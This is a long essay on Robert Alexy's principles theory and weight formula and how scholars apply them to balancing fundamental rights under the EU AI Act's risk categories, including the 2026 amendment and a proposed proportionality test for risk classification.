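# Robert Alexy's principles theory and the balancing of fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

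## Rules, principles and the AI Act's risk categories

Police forces can connect street cameras to software that compares each passing face with a list of wanted or missing people. Live facial recognition may help officers find an abducted child or stop an attack, but it also scans everyone else who walks past, most of whom have given the police no reason to look. Public safety and privacy conflict here, and EU law protects both. The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, bans the police from using such systems in public places but allows exceptions. Whoever decides whether an exception applies has to weigh the gain in safety against the loss of privacy.

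Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher at the University of Kiel, developed one of the best-known theories of how to balance constitutional rights. He holds that these rights are principles, and that courts should resolve collisions between principles by a structured form of weighing. His main book on the subject, *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, appeared in German in 1985 and in English in 2002. European legal scholars have since applied his theory to the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights.

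### Rules and principles

Alexy's theory distinguishes two kinds of legal norm, rules and principles. A rule, such as a speed limit, is a definitive command. If it is valid and its conditions hold, the person it binds must do exactly what it requires, and either complies or does not. Lawyers apply rules by subsumption, which means checking whether the facts of a case meet the rule's conditions.

Principles, by contrast, can be satisfied to different degrees. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), Alexy defines them as optimization requirements, meaning that something must be realised to the greatest extent legally and factually possible. The factual possibilities depend on the means available, and the legal possibilities depend mostly on conflicting principles. For example, a camera system that immediately deletes every face without a match satisfies the principle of privacy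 better than one that stores the footage for a month, and having no system would satisfy it better still. Taken alone, the principle of privacy favours having no system. But this requirement is only provisional ("prima facie", in Alexy's terms) until someone has compared it with the requirements of public safety. This comparison, called balancing, is the form of application specific to principles.

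Alexy started from the work of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Dworkin attacked the view that law consists of rules alone. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will was formally valid. The judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that rules apply in an all-or-nothing fashion, while principles have a dimension of weight. Alexy kept the claim that the two differ in kind and not merely in how general they are, but he defined principles as norms that can be satisfied to different degrees. He also counted collective goods such as public safety among the principles, whereas Dworkin usually kept that word for individual rights and called collective goals "policies".

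Alexy and Dworkin disagreed about constitutional rights. In *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, Alexy (2012) writes that Dworkin denied that judges apply these rights by balancing and held that they must work out what morality requires. Alexy therefore classifies Dworkin's position as a version of the view that rights are rules, "albeit one of a special kind".

Alexy argues against treating rights as rules because of how constitutions limit rights. The German constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees life and bodily integrity but permits interference with them on the basis of a statute. Read as a rule, the second clause would allow any interference as long as parliament had passed a law, and the right would no longer bind the legislature. Freedom of science has the opposite problem, because the Basic Law attaches no explicit limit to it. Read as a rule, it would protect medical experiments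 on human beings as long as they advanced research. Objecting that the subjects of those experiments also have rights already involves balancing. The argument is strong against a literal reading of rights but weaker against Dworkin, who never proposed one.

### The proportionality test

The German Federal Constitutional Court uses a three-part proportionality test to review laws that limit rights, and courts in many other countries have adopted it. The first two parts are suitability and necessity, followed by balancing, which is also called proportionality in the narrower sense.

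Suitability rules out a measure that burdens one principle without promoting the aim for which the legislature adopted it. Alexy illustrates this with a 1980 decision on hunting licences. German law required all applicants to pass a shooting examination, including those who wanted to hunt only with falcons. The Court found that the examination did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. The requirement therefore restricted falconers' general freedom of action for no good reason, and the Court declared it unconstitutional. Such cases are rare, since most laws advance their aims at least a little.

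Necessity matters more in practice. When two means serve an aim about equally well, the state must choose the one that interferes less with the opposing principle. Another decision of 1980 concerned a ban on Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, which was meant to stop consumers from mistaking them for chocolate. The Court held that a duty to label the sweets would protect consumers just as effectively and burden the makers less, so it struck down the ban.

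Both parts express what economists call Pareto-optimality, the idea that one position should be improved if this can be done without worsening another. Dropping the shooting test helped falconers without hindering the legislature's aim. Alexy adds that the milder means must also leave every third interest unaffected. If labels had protected consumers equally well but seriously harmed some other protected interest, choosing between a label and a ban would have involved a trade-off, and the Court would have had to balance the competing interests.

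The first two parts leave many conflicts unresolved because every available measure would disadvantage someone. Proportionality in the narrower sense governs these cases through the law of balancing: the more a measure impairs one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Suppose that police scanned every face in a city centre for six months to catch a bicycle thief. The method might work, and perhaps no gentler method would work as well. It would still be disproportionate, since it would seriously interfere with the privacy of thousands of people for an aim of minor importance. Alexy later expressed this comparison as a quotient, the weight formula.

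### Why the test follows from the nature of principles

Alexy argues that the proportionality test follows logically from the definition of a principle, and that the definition follows from the test. If a norm requires something to be realised as far as the facts and the law allow, it forbids sacrifices that achieve nothing (suitability) and sacrifices that a milder means would avoid (necessity). Where a sacrifice is unavoidable, the gain on the other side must be important enough to justify the loss. Conversely, a court that applies all three parts of the test to a right already treats that right as something to realise as far as possible.

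Two critics dispute this derivation. One of them, Kai Möller, argues that the "greatest extent possible" can only mean the correct extent, and that moral argument determines what is correct. Alexy agrees that moral argument is necessary, since judges cannot otherwise establish how serious an interference is. But he replies that a serious interference for the sake of a trivial gain cannot be correct, so correctness depends on balancing. This reply works well for the extreme case but gives less support to the claim that balancing decides every case.

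Ralf Poscher points out that a court could apply a weaker standard, striking down only grossly disproportionate measures or protecting only a guaranteed minimum of each right. Alexy regards the first option as the ordinary test with some discretion added for the legislature. He treats the second as a real alternative but rejects it, because it would permit a serious interference for a weak reason as long as the minimum remained intact.

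The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, contains elements of both ideas. Under Article 52(1), a limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate, which requires that it be necessary and serve either a genuine objective of general interest or the rights of others. Critics of Alexy's theory such as Matthias Jestaedt maintain that rights have the character of principles only where a constitution's drafters gave it to them. Alexy thinks that rights necessarily have this character, because constitutional rights turn abstract human rights into positive law, and abstract rights inevitably collide. The disagreement has little practical effect in EU law because, as Alexy notes, the Charter's drafters wrote proportionality into it.

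The reference to a right's essence is harder to classify. It appears to be a rule protecting a core that no public interest can outweigh. But Alexy, discussing a similar guarantee in the Basic Law, considers it highly unlikely that anyone could identify such a core without balancing. If he is right, the essence of a right is whatever remains after proper balancing, and the clause adds little. Otherwise, Article 52(1) sets a limit that his theory does not capture.

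### How the AI Act combines the two

Alexy holds that constitution-makers can settle a conflict of principles in advance by issuing a rule. His example is the Basic Law's abolition of the death penalty, which judges must apply without weighing principles. When a rule is vague or depends on evaluative terms, however, the principles behind it become relevant again. Alexy developed this point for constitutions, but it applies readily to legislation, and the AI Act contains both kinds of rule.

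The Act's basic concept is risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition does not include a system's benefits, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left it unchanged. Commentators usually distinguish four risk categories: unacceptable (Article 5), high (Article 6), limited and minimal. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are mainly subject to transparency duties under Article 50, and the Act imposes hardly any duties on minimal-risk systems.

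Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. They include social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of AI to infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a chapter on this article, describes the approach as top-down because the legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving others to assess it in each case. Article 5 works like a rule in this respect, but *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises that applying it requires a case-by-case assessment. Words such as "disproportionate" help explain why.

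The provision on live facial recognition goes furthest in this direction. The police may use it in public places only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

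National law must permit the use, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise it beforehand, though in an emergency the police may begin first and apply within 24 hours. Under Article 5(2) and (3), the authority must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would occur without the system and the consequences of its use for everyone's rights and freedoms. It may approve only a use that is necessary and proportionate. The legislature therefore laid down a rule and required balancing within its exceptions.

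Article 6 relies more heavily on lists. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services such as welfare benefits and credit;
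- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

A program that filters job applications belongs on the list whether or not a particular employer uses it harmlessly.

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. The provider (the company or body that develops the system or has it developed) decides for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment.

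Two further articles apply to systems classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout a system's life. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no standard for acceptability. Article 27 requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not to uses in critical infrastructure. Before first use, these deployers must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise. None of these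 requirements expressly obliges them to weigh the harms against the purpose of the use.

### The 2026 amendment and the duties in force

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, changed the AI Act's timetable and some of its content. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates for most of the provisions described above are now as follows.

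| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5, original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50, transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 5, two new prohibitions | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 6, 9 and 27 for systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 6 and 9 for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the prohibitions and transparency duties apply, but the duties to manage risk and assess the impact on rights do not. Live facial recognition is a partial exception, since Article 5(2) already requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before it can be authorised. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice by about early 2026, although enforcement had been possible since August 2025.

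The amendment also made smaller changes to the high-risk provisions. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software used purely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Deployers may now reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register their systems, but they need to submit less information.

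The new prohibitions concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that these bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified the interference under Article 52(1), stating that the bans have a basis in law, protect the rights of others, respect the essence of both freedoms and are proportionate. The rule still requires some weighing, because a provider whose system was not meant to produce such material, but foreseeably can, breaks it only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

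## The weight formula, its critics and Wilburg's flexible system

The law of balancing requires courts to compare the damage to one principle with the importance of another, but it does not explain how. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas concluded that judges have no rational standards for this, so weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Bernhard Schlink, a constitutional lawyer, thought weighing ultimately depended on subjective decisions. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) replied to both with a formula that sets out which judgements balancing requires and how they combine.

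### The formula and its scale

The weight formula applies when a measure, such as a ban or an award of damages, interferes with one principle (i) for the sake of another (j):

W(i,j) = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

W(i,j) is the concrete weight of principle i, meaning its weight relative to principle j in the circumstances of the case. If it is above 1, principle i prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, principle j prevails.

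| Variable | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Ii | How seriously the measure interferes with principle i | 1, 2, 4 |
| Ij | How seriously principle j would suffer without the measure | 1, 2, 4 |
| Wi, Wj | The abstract weight of each principle, regardless of the case | 1, 2, 4 |
| Ri, Rj | How reliable the factual assumptions on each side are | 1, ½, ¼ |

The intensity in the numerator is the loss that the state's measure causes, and the intensity in the denominator is the loss that would follow if the state did nothing. Abstract weights often cancel out because many constitutional principles rank equally, though Alexy gives the right to life a higher weight than the general freedom of action.

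The values 1, 2 and 4 stand for light, moderate and serious. Alexy takes these classes from legal practice. The German Federal Constitutional Court regarded compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, whereas a ban on all tobacco products would be serious. Since the health risks of smoking are serious, the warnings score 1/4. The Court called the result "obvious". Alexy rejects a continuous scale because lawyers cannot measure interferences that finely. He allows a nine-step scale, which divides each class into three, but a further division would produce classes such as "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody could understand or justify.

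The numbers form a geometric sequence, in which each value is double the one before. Alexy also considers the values 1, 2 and 3, with subtraction instead of division. With three classes he finds little reason to prefer either method, but with nine their results diverge. He imagines a court imposing life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, which combines the gravest interference with the weakest reason. Subtraction gives the prisoner's freedom a weight of 8 (9 − 1), while division gives it 256 (256 ÷ 1). Alexy prefers the second result because he believes the power of a right grows faster than the interference with it.

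The doubling makes the result larger but does not change which side wins. Dividing powers of two means subtracting their exponents, so the quotient exceeds 1 exactly when the difference between the exponents exceeds 0. For two principles, the formula therefore amounts to counting steps. One more step of intensity counts as much as one more step of abstract weight, and one less step of reliability cancels either. Alexy assumes that intensity and abstract weight have equal influence, and a lawyer who disagreed would need a different formula.

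### The Titanic case

Alexy's main example is a 1992 decision. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages, and the magazine took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. Freedom of expression (principle i) collided with the officer's personality right (principle j), which protects a person's dignity and reputation. The Court reasoned that the damages might discourage the magazine's staff from continuing to work as they had. It therefore considered them a serious interference with free expression, which makes Ii 4 for both insults.

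The first insult, "born murderer", belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave people invented surnames at birth. It had called the federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker, a "born citizen". In this context, the Court considered the interference with the officer's right moderate at most, and perhaps only light. The formula gives 4/2 = 2 for a moderate interference or 4/1 = 4 for a light one, so freedom of expression prevails and the damages for this insult are not justified.

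The Court judged the word "cripple" humiliating and a serious breach of the officer's right. The result is 4/4 = 1, a stalemate, and the damages stand. Alexy grades the case in words, but these figures follow directly from his scale.

A stalemate means that the constitution permits the state either to take the measure or not to take it. Here the Constitutional Court found no flaw in the Düsseldorf court's balancing and left its decision in place. When the measure is a statute, the discretion belongs to the legislature. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, imagines a parliament that limits the nitrogen oxide in waste gas from brown coal power plants to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If the limit affects business freedom and environmental protection equally, the constitution requires neither a stricter limit nor a looser one, and the constitutional court must accept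 parliament's choice. Supporters of the theory use this point against Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who warned that proportionality review would take decisions away from democratic parliaments.

But the amount of discretion depends on the scale. As Borowski observes, a coarse scale produces more stalemates than a fine one. Alexy regards the word "cripple" as a very serious violation because it attacks the officer's dignity. On the nine-step scale it would score 256. Unless the damages also scored 256, the result would fall below 1, and the officer's right would prevail outright.

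### Uncertain facts and several principles

The reliability values follow from what Alexy calls a second law of balancing, under which the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain the assumptions behind it must be. An assumption has a value of 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false.

Alexy uses the Court's decision on cannabis to illustrate this. The Court upheld a criminal ban although it was uncertain whether the ban was necessary to protect public health, and it accepted parliament's assumptions as "maintainable". Rj is therefore ½. Even if the dangers of the drug are serious, the denominator is at most 4 × ½ = 2. The ban certainly restricts liberty, so Ri is 1. Since the Court upheld the ban, the quotient cannot exceed 1, and Alexy infers that the interference with liberty was moderate at most. This inference holds only if the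 Court's reasoning had the structure of the formula.

When more than two principles collide, Alexy multiplies the three values for each principle and adds up the products on each side. He requires that principles on the same side not overlap in substance. Live facial recognition, for example, affects privacy and data protection, but these rights largely protect people against the same harm, so adding them in full would count that harm twice. If the cameras also discouraged people from attending demonstrations, that would be a separate loss to freedom of assembly.

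Once lawyers add products, the choice of numbers can decide a case. If abstract weights and reliability are equal, four light interferences match one serious interference on Alexy's scale. If "serious" counted as 3, three light interferences would be enough.

### Wilburg's flexible system

Private law has an older model for combining reasons of different strength. Walter Wilburg, an Austrian law professor in Graz, worked on the elements of liability in the 1940s and presented his "flexible system" in a lecture in 1950. The traditional law of damages usually based liability on fault and treated strict liability, such as that of railways, as an exception. Wilburg wanted courts to consider several elements together: a defect or fault on the defendant's side, the danger the defendant created, the closeness of the causal link, and the financial position of both parties. Each element can be present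 to a greater or lesser degree, and their combined force decides whether the defendant must pay.

Suppose a company blasts rock near a village and a stone smashes through a roof, although the workers took every precaution. The company is liable because the blasting directly caused the damage and was dangerous enough to make up for the absence of fault. A cyclist who damages a fence creates far less danger, so a court would normally hold the cyclist liable only for careless riding.

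Alexy (2000), in *On the Structure of Legal Principles*, credits Wilburg with anticipating major developments in the debate about rules and principles, and cites Lothar Michael's 1997 comparison of the two theories. Both theories grade reasons, whereas under a traditional rule a court checks only whether a condition is met. However, Wilburg's elements combine towards one legal result, such as liability, while Alexy's principles collide and favour opposite results. A court using Wilburg's system must therefore decide how much combined force is enough. Alexy's formula sets the threshold at 1, where the two sides are equal. The contrast is weaker when several principles are involved, because those on the same side of the fraction add up much as Wilburg's elements do.

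This comparison relies on Wilburg's own account of liability, but later lawyers changed the idea. In *Das bewegliche System*, Paas (2021) traces it through Franz Bydlinski's and Claus-Wilhelm Canaris's adaptations up to current law, and rejects the belief that lawyers all understand it the same way.

No scholar appears to have applied Wilburg's system to the AI Act. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) presented the nearest parallel, a proposal for deciding what counts as an AI system. It uses three factors: how much data or specialist knowledge went into developing the system, how far the system creates know-how during operation, and how indeterminate its outputs are. All three are matters of degree and are intended to help separate AI from simpler software such as spelling checkers.

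### Whether values share a scale

Many critics argue that balancing compares things with no common measure. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia likened it to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. On this view, no unit measures both the insult and the order to pay 12,000 marks in the Titanic case.

Alexy replies that courts compare the insult and the payment indirectly, by how important each is from the point of view of the constitution, and that they need only a rough scale to do so. People who disagree about what the constitution requires already assume a common standpoint from which one of them could be wrong. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, adds that even T. Alexander Aleinikoff, whom critics often cite for this objection, accepted that a buyer can weigh apples against oranges or compare their prices. Aleinikoff's concern was where judges would find a scale that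 did not simply express their own preferences.

Alexy answers that concern with rational argument about the constitution, which cannot guarantee agreement. Borowski therefore defends the moderate claim that balancing leads rationally to a single result in some cases but not all. The tobacco warnings are a good example of an easy case. It is harder to say whether there are enough such cases to make the method useful, and the formula provides no way to tell.

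A more technical objection is that the formula does arithmetic on a ranking. Light, moderate and serious put interferences in order, but they don't specify whether a serious interference is twice or ten times as bad as a moderate one. Niels Petersen argued that multiplying and dividing such values lets an arbitrary choice of numbers determine the result. Borowski answers that the numbers only illustrate a judgement, and that a court needs to know which side is heavier, not by how much.

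This reply works for the Titanic case, where only the two intensities matter and any rising series of numbers produces the same winner, but it is less convincing when abstract weights differ. Suppose a serious interference with a principle of low abstract weight collides with a moderate interference with a principle of moderate abstract weight. Alexy's values give (4 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 1, a stalemate. If "serious" counted as 3, the second principle would win, and if it counted as 5, the first would. A lawyer who relies on the full formula therefore has to defend the numbers as well as the classes.

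### The moral judgement behind the numbers

The formula also looks more neutral than it is. Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that proportionality analysis is falsely presented as "totally extraneous to any moral reasoning". Matthias Jestaedt complains that the formula contains no method for identifying or measuring the weights that judges put into it.

Alexy accepts that the formula provides no values. Each number stands for a statement, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which judges must justify. In the Titanic case, the second result depended on the moral view that calling a disabled person a "cripple" is humiliating. In a 2006 decision, the Court spent ten pages justifying its assessment of the intensity of one interference.

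Alexy compares using the weight formula to applying a rule. German law punishes murder with life imprisonment and counts a treacherous killing as murder. Before applying this rule to someone who killed a sleeping person, a judge has to explain why such a killing is treacherous. Logic connects the premises but does not prove them. Alexy argues that the formula likewise connects the premises of a balancing decision and shows which of them need a defence.

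This is a good answer to the charge that balancing must be arbitrary, but the risk Tsakyrakis describes remains. A court could call an interference "moderate" and use the arithmetic to hide the lack of an argument. How much the formula helps depends on whether judges publish their reasons for each grade.

### Rights as firm limits

Other critics fear that balancing weakens rights. If a court treats a right as one interest among others, a sufficiently important public aim can always defeat it. For this reason, Habermas objected to treating rights like values.

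According to De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, Dworkin accepted balancing when the rights of individuals conflict, but not when an individual faces the government. He did not count the majority's wishes as a competing right, and would let them limit an important right only in special circumstances, such as an emergency or a clear and substantial risk. On this view, the Court was entitled to balance in the Titanic case but should not have weighed personal liberty against public health in the cannabis case.

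Alexy replies that the geometric sequence reflects the growing strength of rights under serious interference. But the values for the public aim grow in the same way, so a very serious threat to public safety also scores 256, which weakens his reply. Although the sequence makes a right look stronger against a trivial aim, a serious interference would outweigh a trivial aim on any rising scale.

Alexy's other replies are more persuasive. Balancing can itself produce firm rules. He cites a case in which a trial put the accused at risk of a stroke or heart attack. The Court held that the right to life takes priority over criminal justice where there is a clear and specific danger of death or serious bodily harm. The conditions under which one principle prevails then form a rule, which judges can apply to later cases of the same kind.

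Möller argues that some cases exclude balancing. Alexy fits these cases into his formula by giving a principle an abstract weight of zero, so that it never counts, or an infinite weight, so that it always outweighs the others. Racial "purity", which Borowski names as an aim that can never justify limiting a right, would have a weight of zero. But someone must first decide, for reasons other than balancing, that the limit is absolute. Poscher's proposal of a guaranteed minimum for each right would need a similar prior decision.

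### How far courts follow the model

Alexy offers his theory partly as a description of how the German Constitutional Court reasons. The description fits disputes between private parties, such as the Titanic case, and decisions that uphold a statute, such as those on tobacco and cannabis. When the Court strikes down a statute at the balancing stage, it usually relies on narrower grounds.

One such case concerned a law in the state of Hesse that obliged publishers to give a free copy of every publication to designated state libraries. The Court accepted the aim but required compensation for a publisher of expensive art books with small print runs. In another case, a law required publication when a person lost legal capacity because of alcoholism or wastefulness. The government said that this protected public trust, but only about a tenth of all losses of legal capacity had these causes, and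 the law did not require publication in the rest. The Court found the law inconsistent and suspected that its real purpose was to stigmatise. The judges did not need to decide in either case whether one value was weightier than another. They have sometimes weighed values when striking down provisions of criminal law or procedure, but mostly to correct details, for example by shortening the list of crimes for which the authorities may use a measure.

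Alexy's model also fits the practice of European courts only loosely. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg often reviews balancing that national courts have already done. In *Axel Springer v. Germany* (2012), a dispute between press freedom and privacy, it said it would need "strong reasons" to replace the national courts' view with its own if they had followed the criteria in its case law. De Hert finds that Strasbourg and the EU's Court of Justice often depart from the structured test that scholars influenced by Alexy describe. Scholars tend to dismiss the many judgments without this structure as badly reasoned, but De Hert treats them as evidence of how courts work. He argues that judges who use the language of balancing often reason in fixed categories, and that their preferences frequently favour the state.

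## Proposals to assess AI risks by balancing

The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to judge a system's risks before it is in use, whereas courts balance rights after someone has brought a case. The Act contains no method for weighing those risks against the system's benefits, and some European scholars want to use Alexy's form of balancing for this.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, apply Alexy's weight formula to the Act most directly. They relied mainly on a May 2023 draft of the Act, so some of the provisions they discuss later changed. They first describe the risk in terms borrowed from climate research, then use the formula to test the resulting risk category.

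### The case against fixed categories

One program that ranks job applicants might automatically reject thousands of people for a large employer, while another sorts a dozen applications for a small office where the manager reads them all anyway. Both are high-risk under the AI Act because of their field of use, and neither qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3) because both profile people.

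Novelli and colleagues argue that legislators who use such categories settle the balance between rights in advance. By listing a whole field of use, legislators judge once and for all that the dangers justify the burdens. The rules are then too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Legislators also treat fundamental rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails. In Alexy's terms, they apply principles as if they were rules.

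Overly strict regulation can harm rights, because people also use AI to protect health or public safety. Novelli and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider the risks that regulation creates, including the risks of whatever replaces a banned system. For example, if a court stops using a biased program, the judges who take over its task may be biased too. A fixed list of high-risk uses also adapts slowly. Under the final Act, the European Commission can add new uses only within the eight areas of Annex III.

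The argument is strongest for fields such as recruitment, where the same kind of software can do very different amounts of damage. But Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories based on broad fields of use make it easier for authorities to approve and monitor systems. A company can also look up its duties in a list instead of having to predict the outcome of a balancing exercise.

### From fields of use to scenarios

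The first stage of the method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC analyses risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and later researchers added response. For a flood, the hazard is heavy rain, the exposure is the number of houses in the valley, the vulnerability is the lack of flood defences, and the response is any existing protection, such as a warning system.

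Novelli and colleagues apply these four factors to a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend:

- **Hazard:** the program is opaque, or its developers trained it on outdated or incomplete data.
- **Exposure:** it affects defendants, and with them principles such as equality and the right to a defence.
- **Vulnerability:** some defendants are poor or belong to a minority, and judges and lawyers may not understand the program's predictions.
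- **Response:** existing rules may require human oversight or forbid the use of postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

The factors also interact. Poor data can make the program overestimate the danger from one ethnic group. A defence lawyer may notice the error and have it corrected if the program is transparent, but if it is opaque, the error may affect every defendant from that group. Outside conditions also matter, such as unclear rules on who is liable for an unjustly long detention.

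Assessors then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, and a matrix with five levels of each gives the risk category. A serious harm with a likelihood of 50% makes the system high-risk, and at 70% the risk becomes unacceptable. The same program could therefore fall into different categories in different courts.

The matrix assigns lenient risk levels to unlikely harms. It classifies a major harm with a likelihood of 15% as a limited risk, for which the Act mainly requires transparency. Few people would accept that treatment for a 15% risk of wrongful imprisonment.

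### The formula applied to risk categories

In the second stage, assessors check whether the category is proportionate. Each category restricts the use of AI and so interferes with the value that the system serves. Novelli and colleagues put this interference in the numerator and the importance of the threatened right in the denominator, and multiply each by its abstract weight. They use one set of numbers throughout:

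| Value | Risk category (interference) | Importance of the threatened right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Unacceptable | Major |
| 4 | High | Severe |
| 2 | Limited | Moderate |
| 1 | Minimal | Light |

Abstract weights take the same values. Novelli and colleagues give two numerical illustrations:

- (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4
- (4 × 4) / (8 × 16) = 1/8

They consider a category proportionate if the result lies between 1 and 4. The category in the first illustration is therefore barely acceptable. The category in the second is too lenient because the burden it imposes is small compared with the right at stake.

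They also mention biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by characteristics that software infers from their faces or bodies, but they do not calculate a result. The final Act bans such software when it infers characteristics such as race, political opinions or religion. It exempts some police uses, which fall into the high-risk category instead, so the choice between these two categories has practical importance. Suppose that police want to use the software, that public safety and privacy have equal abstract weights, and that the importance of privacy is severe (4):

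| Category | Calculation | Result | Under Alexy's threshold of 1 | Under the band of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (ban) | 16/4 | 4 | Disproportionate | Acceptable |
| High | 4/4 | 1 | Permitted | Acceptable |
| Limited | 2/4 | 1/2 | Permitted | Too lenient |
| Minimal | 1/4 | 1/4 | Permitted | Too lenient |

In Alexy's theory, a restriction is impermissible if the result is above 1, so the ban would violate the principle of public safety. Under the band, both a ban and the high-risk category are acceptable, although a ban keeps the software off the market while the high-risk category lets the police use it under conditions.

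The same problem affects the program that predicts reoffending. The 2023 draft banned such programs, but the final Act bans them only if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits. Novelli and colleagues weigh safety against the principle that punishment must depend on personal guilt. They obtain (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4 and conclude that the ban is appropriate. But classifying the program as high-risk would give (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which is also within the band.

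The band comes from British safety law, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so they may have to take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth. This explains why Novelli and colleagues tolerate results above 1. The policy is sensible when the cost is money and the benefit is a worker's life, but it is harder to defend when both sides of the fraction contain fundamental rights or public safety. Novelli and colleagues also do not explain why "grossly disproportionate" should begin at 4.

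The lower limit works similarly. If the burden is smaller than the importance of privacy, stricter duties may still be worthwhile, but only if they would protect privacy better. The formula does not measure how well each category protects privacy. Alexy's test of necessity could help here. If the high-risk duties protected privacy about as well as a ban, the legislature would have to choose them as the milder means. Novelli and colleagues describe this test but do not use it to choose between categories in their examples.

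### How much depends on the numbers

The scale omits 8, which would come between 4 and 16 if each value were double the last, yet both numerical examples contain an 8. The omission might be deliberate, since a ban is a much greater burden than a set of duties, but Novelli and colleagues do not give this reason.

The missing step can change the outcome. Suppose privacy has only moderate importance (2). A ban then scores 16/2 = 8 and is too strict. If a ban had the value 8 instead, it would score 8/2 = 4 and be acceptable, even though the software and its effects on people would be the same.

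Under Alexy's threshold, the ban would fail on either scale. Borowski's defence that it matters only which side is heavier does not work for the band, because whether a result exceeds the upper limit of 4 depends on how far one side outweighs the other. Novelli and colleagues say that they use numbers for clarity and that assessors could make the comparison without them. Without numbers, however, "grossly disproportionate" would again have no precise meaning.

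The fixed value of each category creates another difficulty. A ban always counts as 16, even if the police would lose very little. For example, banning biometric categorisation software that worked no better than chance would hardly affect public safety. Novelli and colleagues object to legislators who judge the danger of a system by its category, but they judge the burden of regulation in the same way. They could solve this problem by assessing the burden separately in each scenario.

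They also omit the reliability of the factual assumptions to keep the explanation simple. Reliability matters a great deal for new technology, whose effects are often uncertain. In the case where the importance of privacy is 4, if the harm to privacy is plausible but not well established, its reliability on Alexy's scale is ½. The ban's score then rises from 4 to 16 / (4 × ½) = 8, which is outside the band, while the high-risk category's score rises from 1 to 2 and remains acceptable. If the benefit to public safety is just as uncertain, the two factors of ½ cancel out and the scores return to 4 and 1.

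The likelihood in the risk matrix does not replace this variable. The matrix would treat a 30% probability of harm the same way whether an assessor estimated it after studying years of court records or guessed it.

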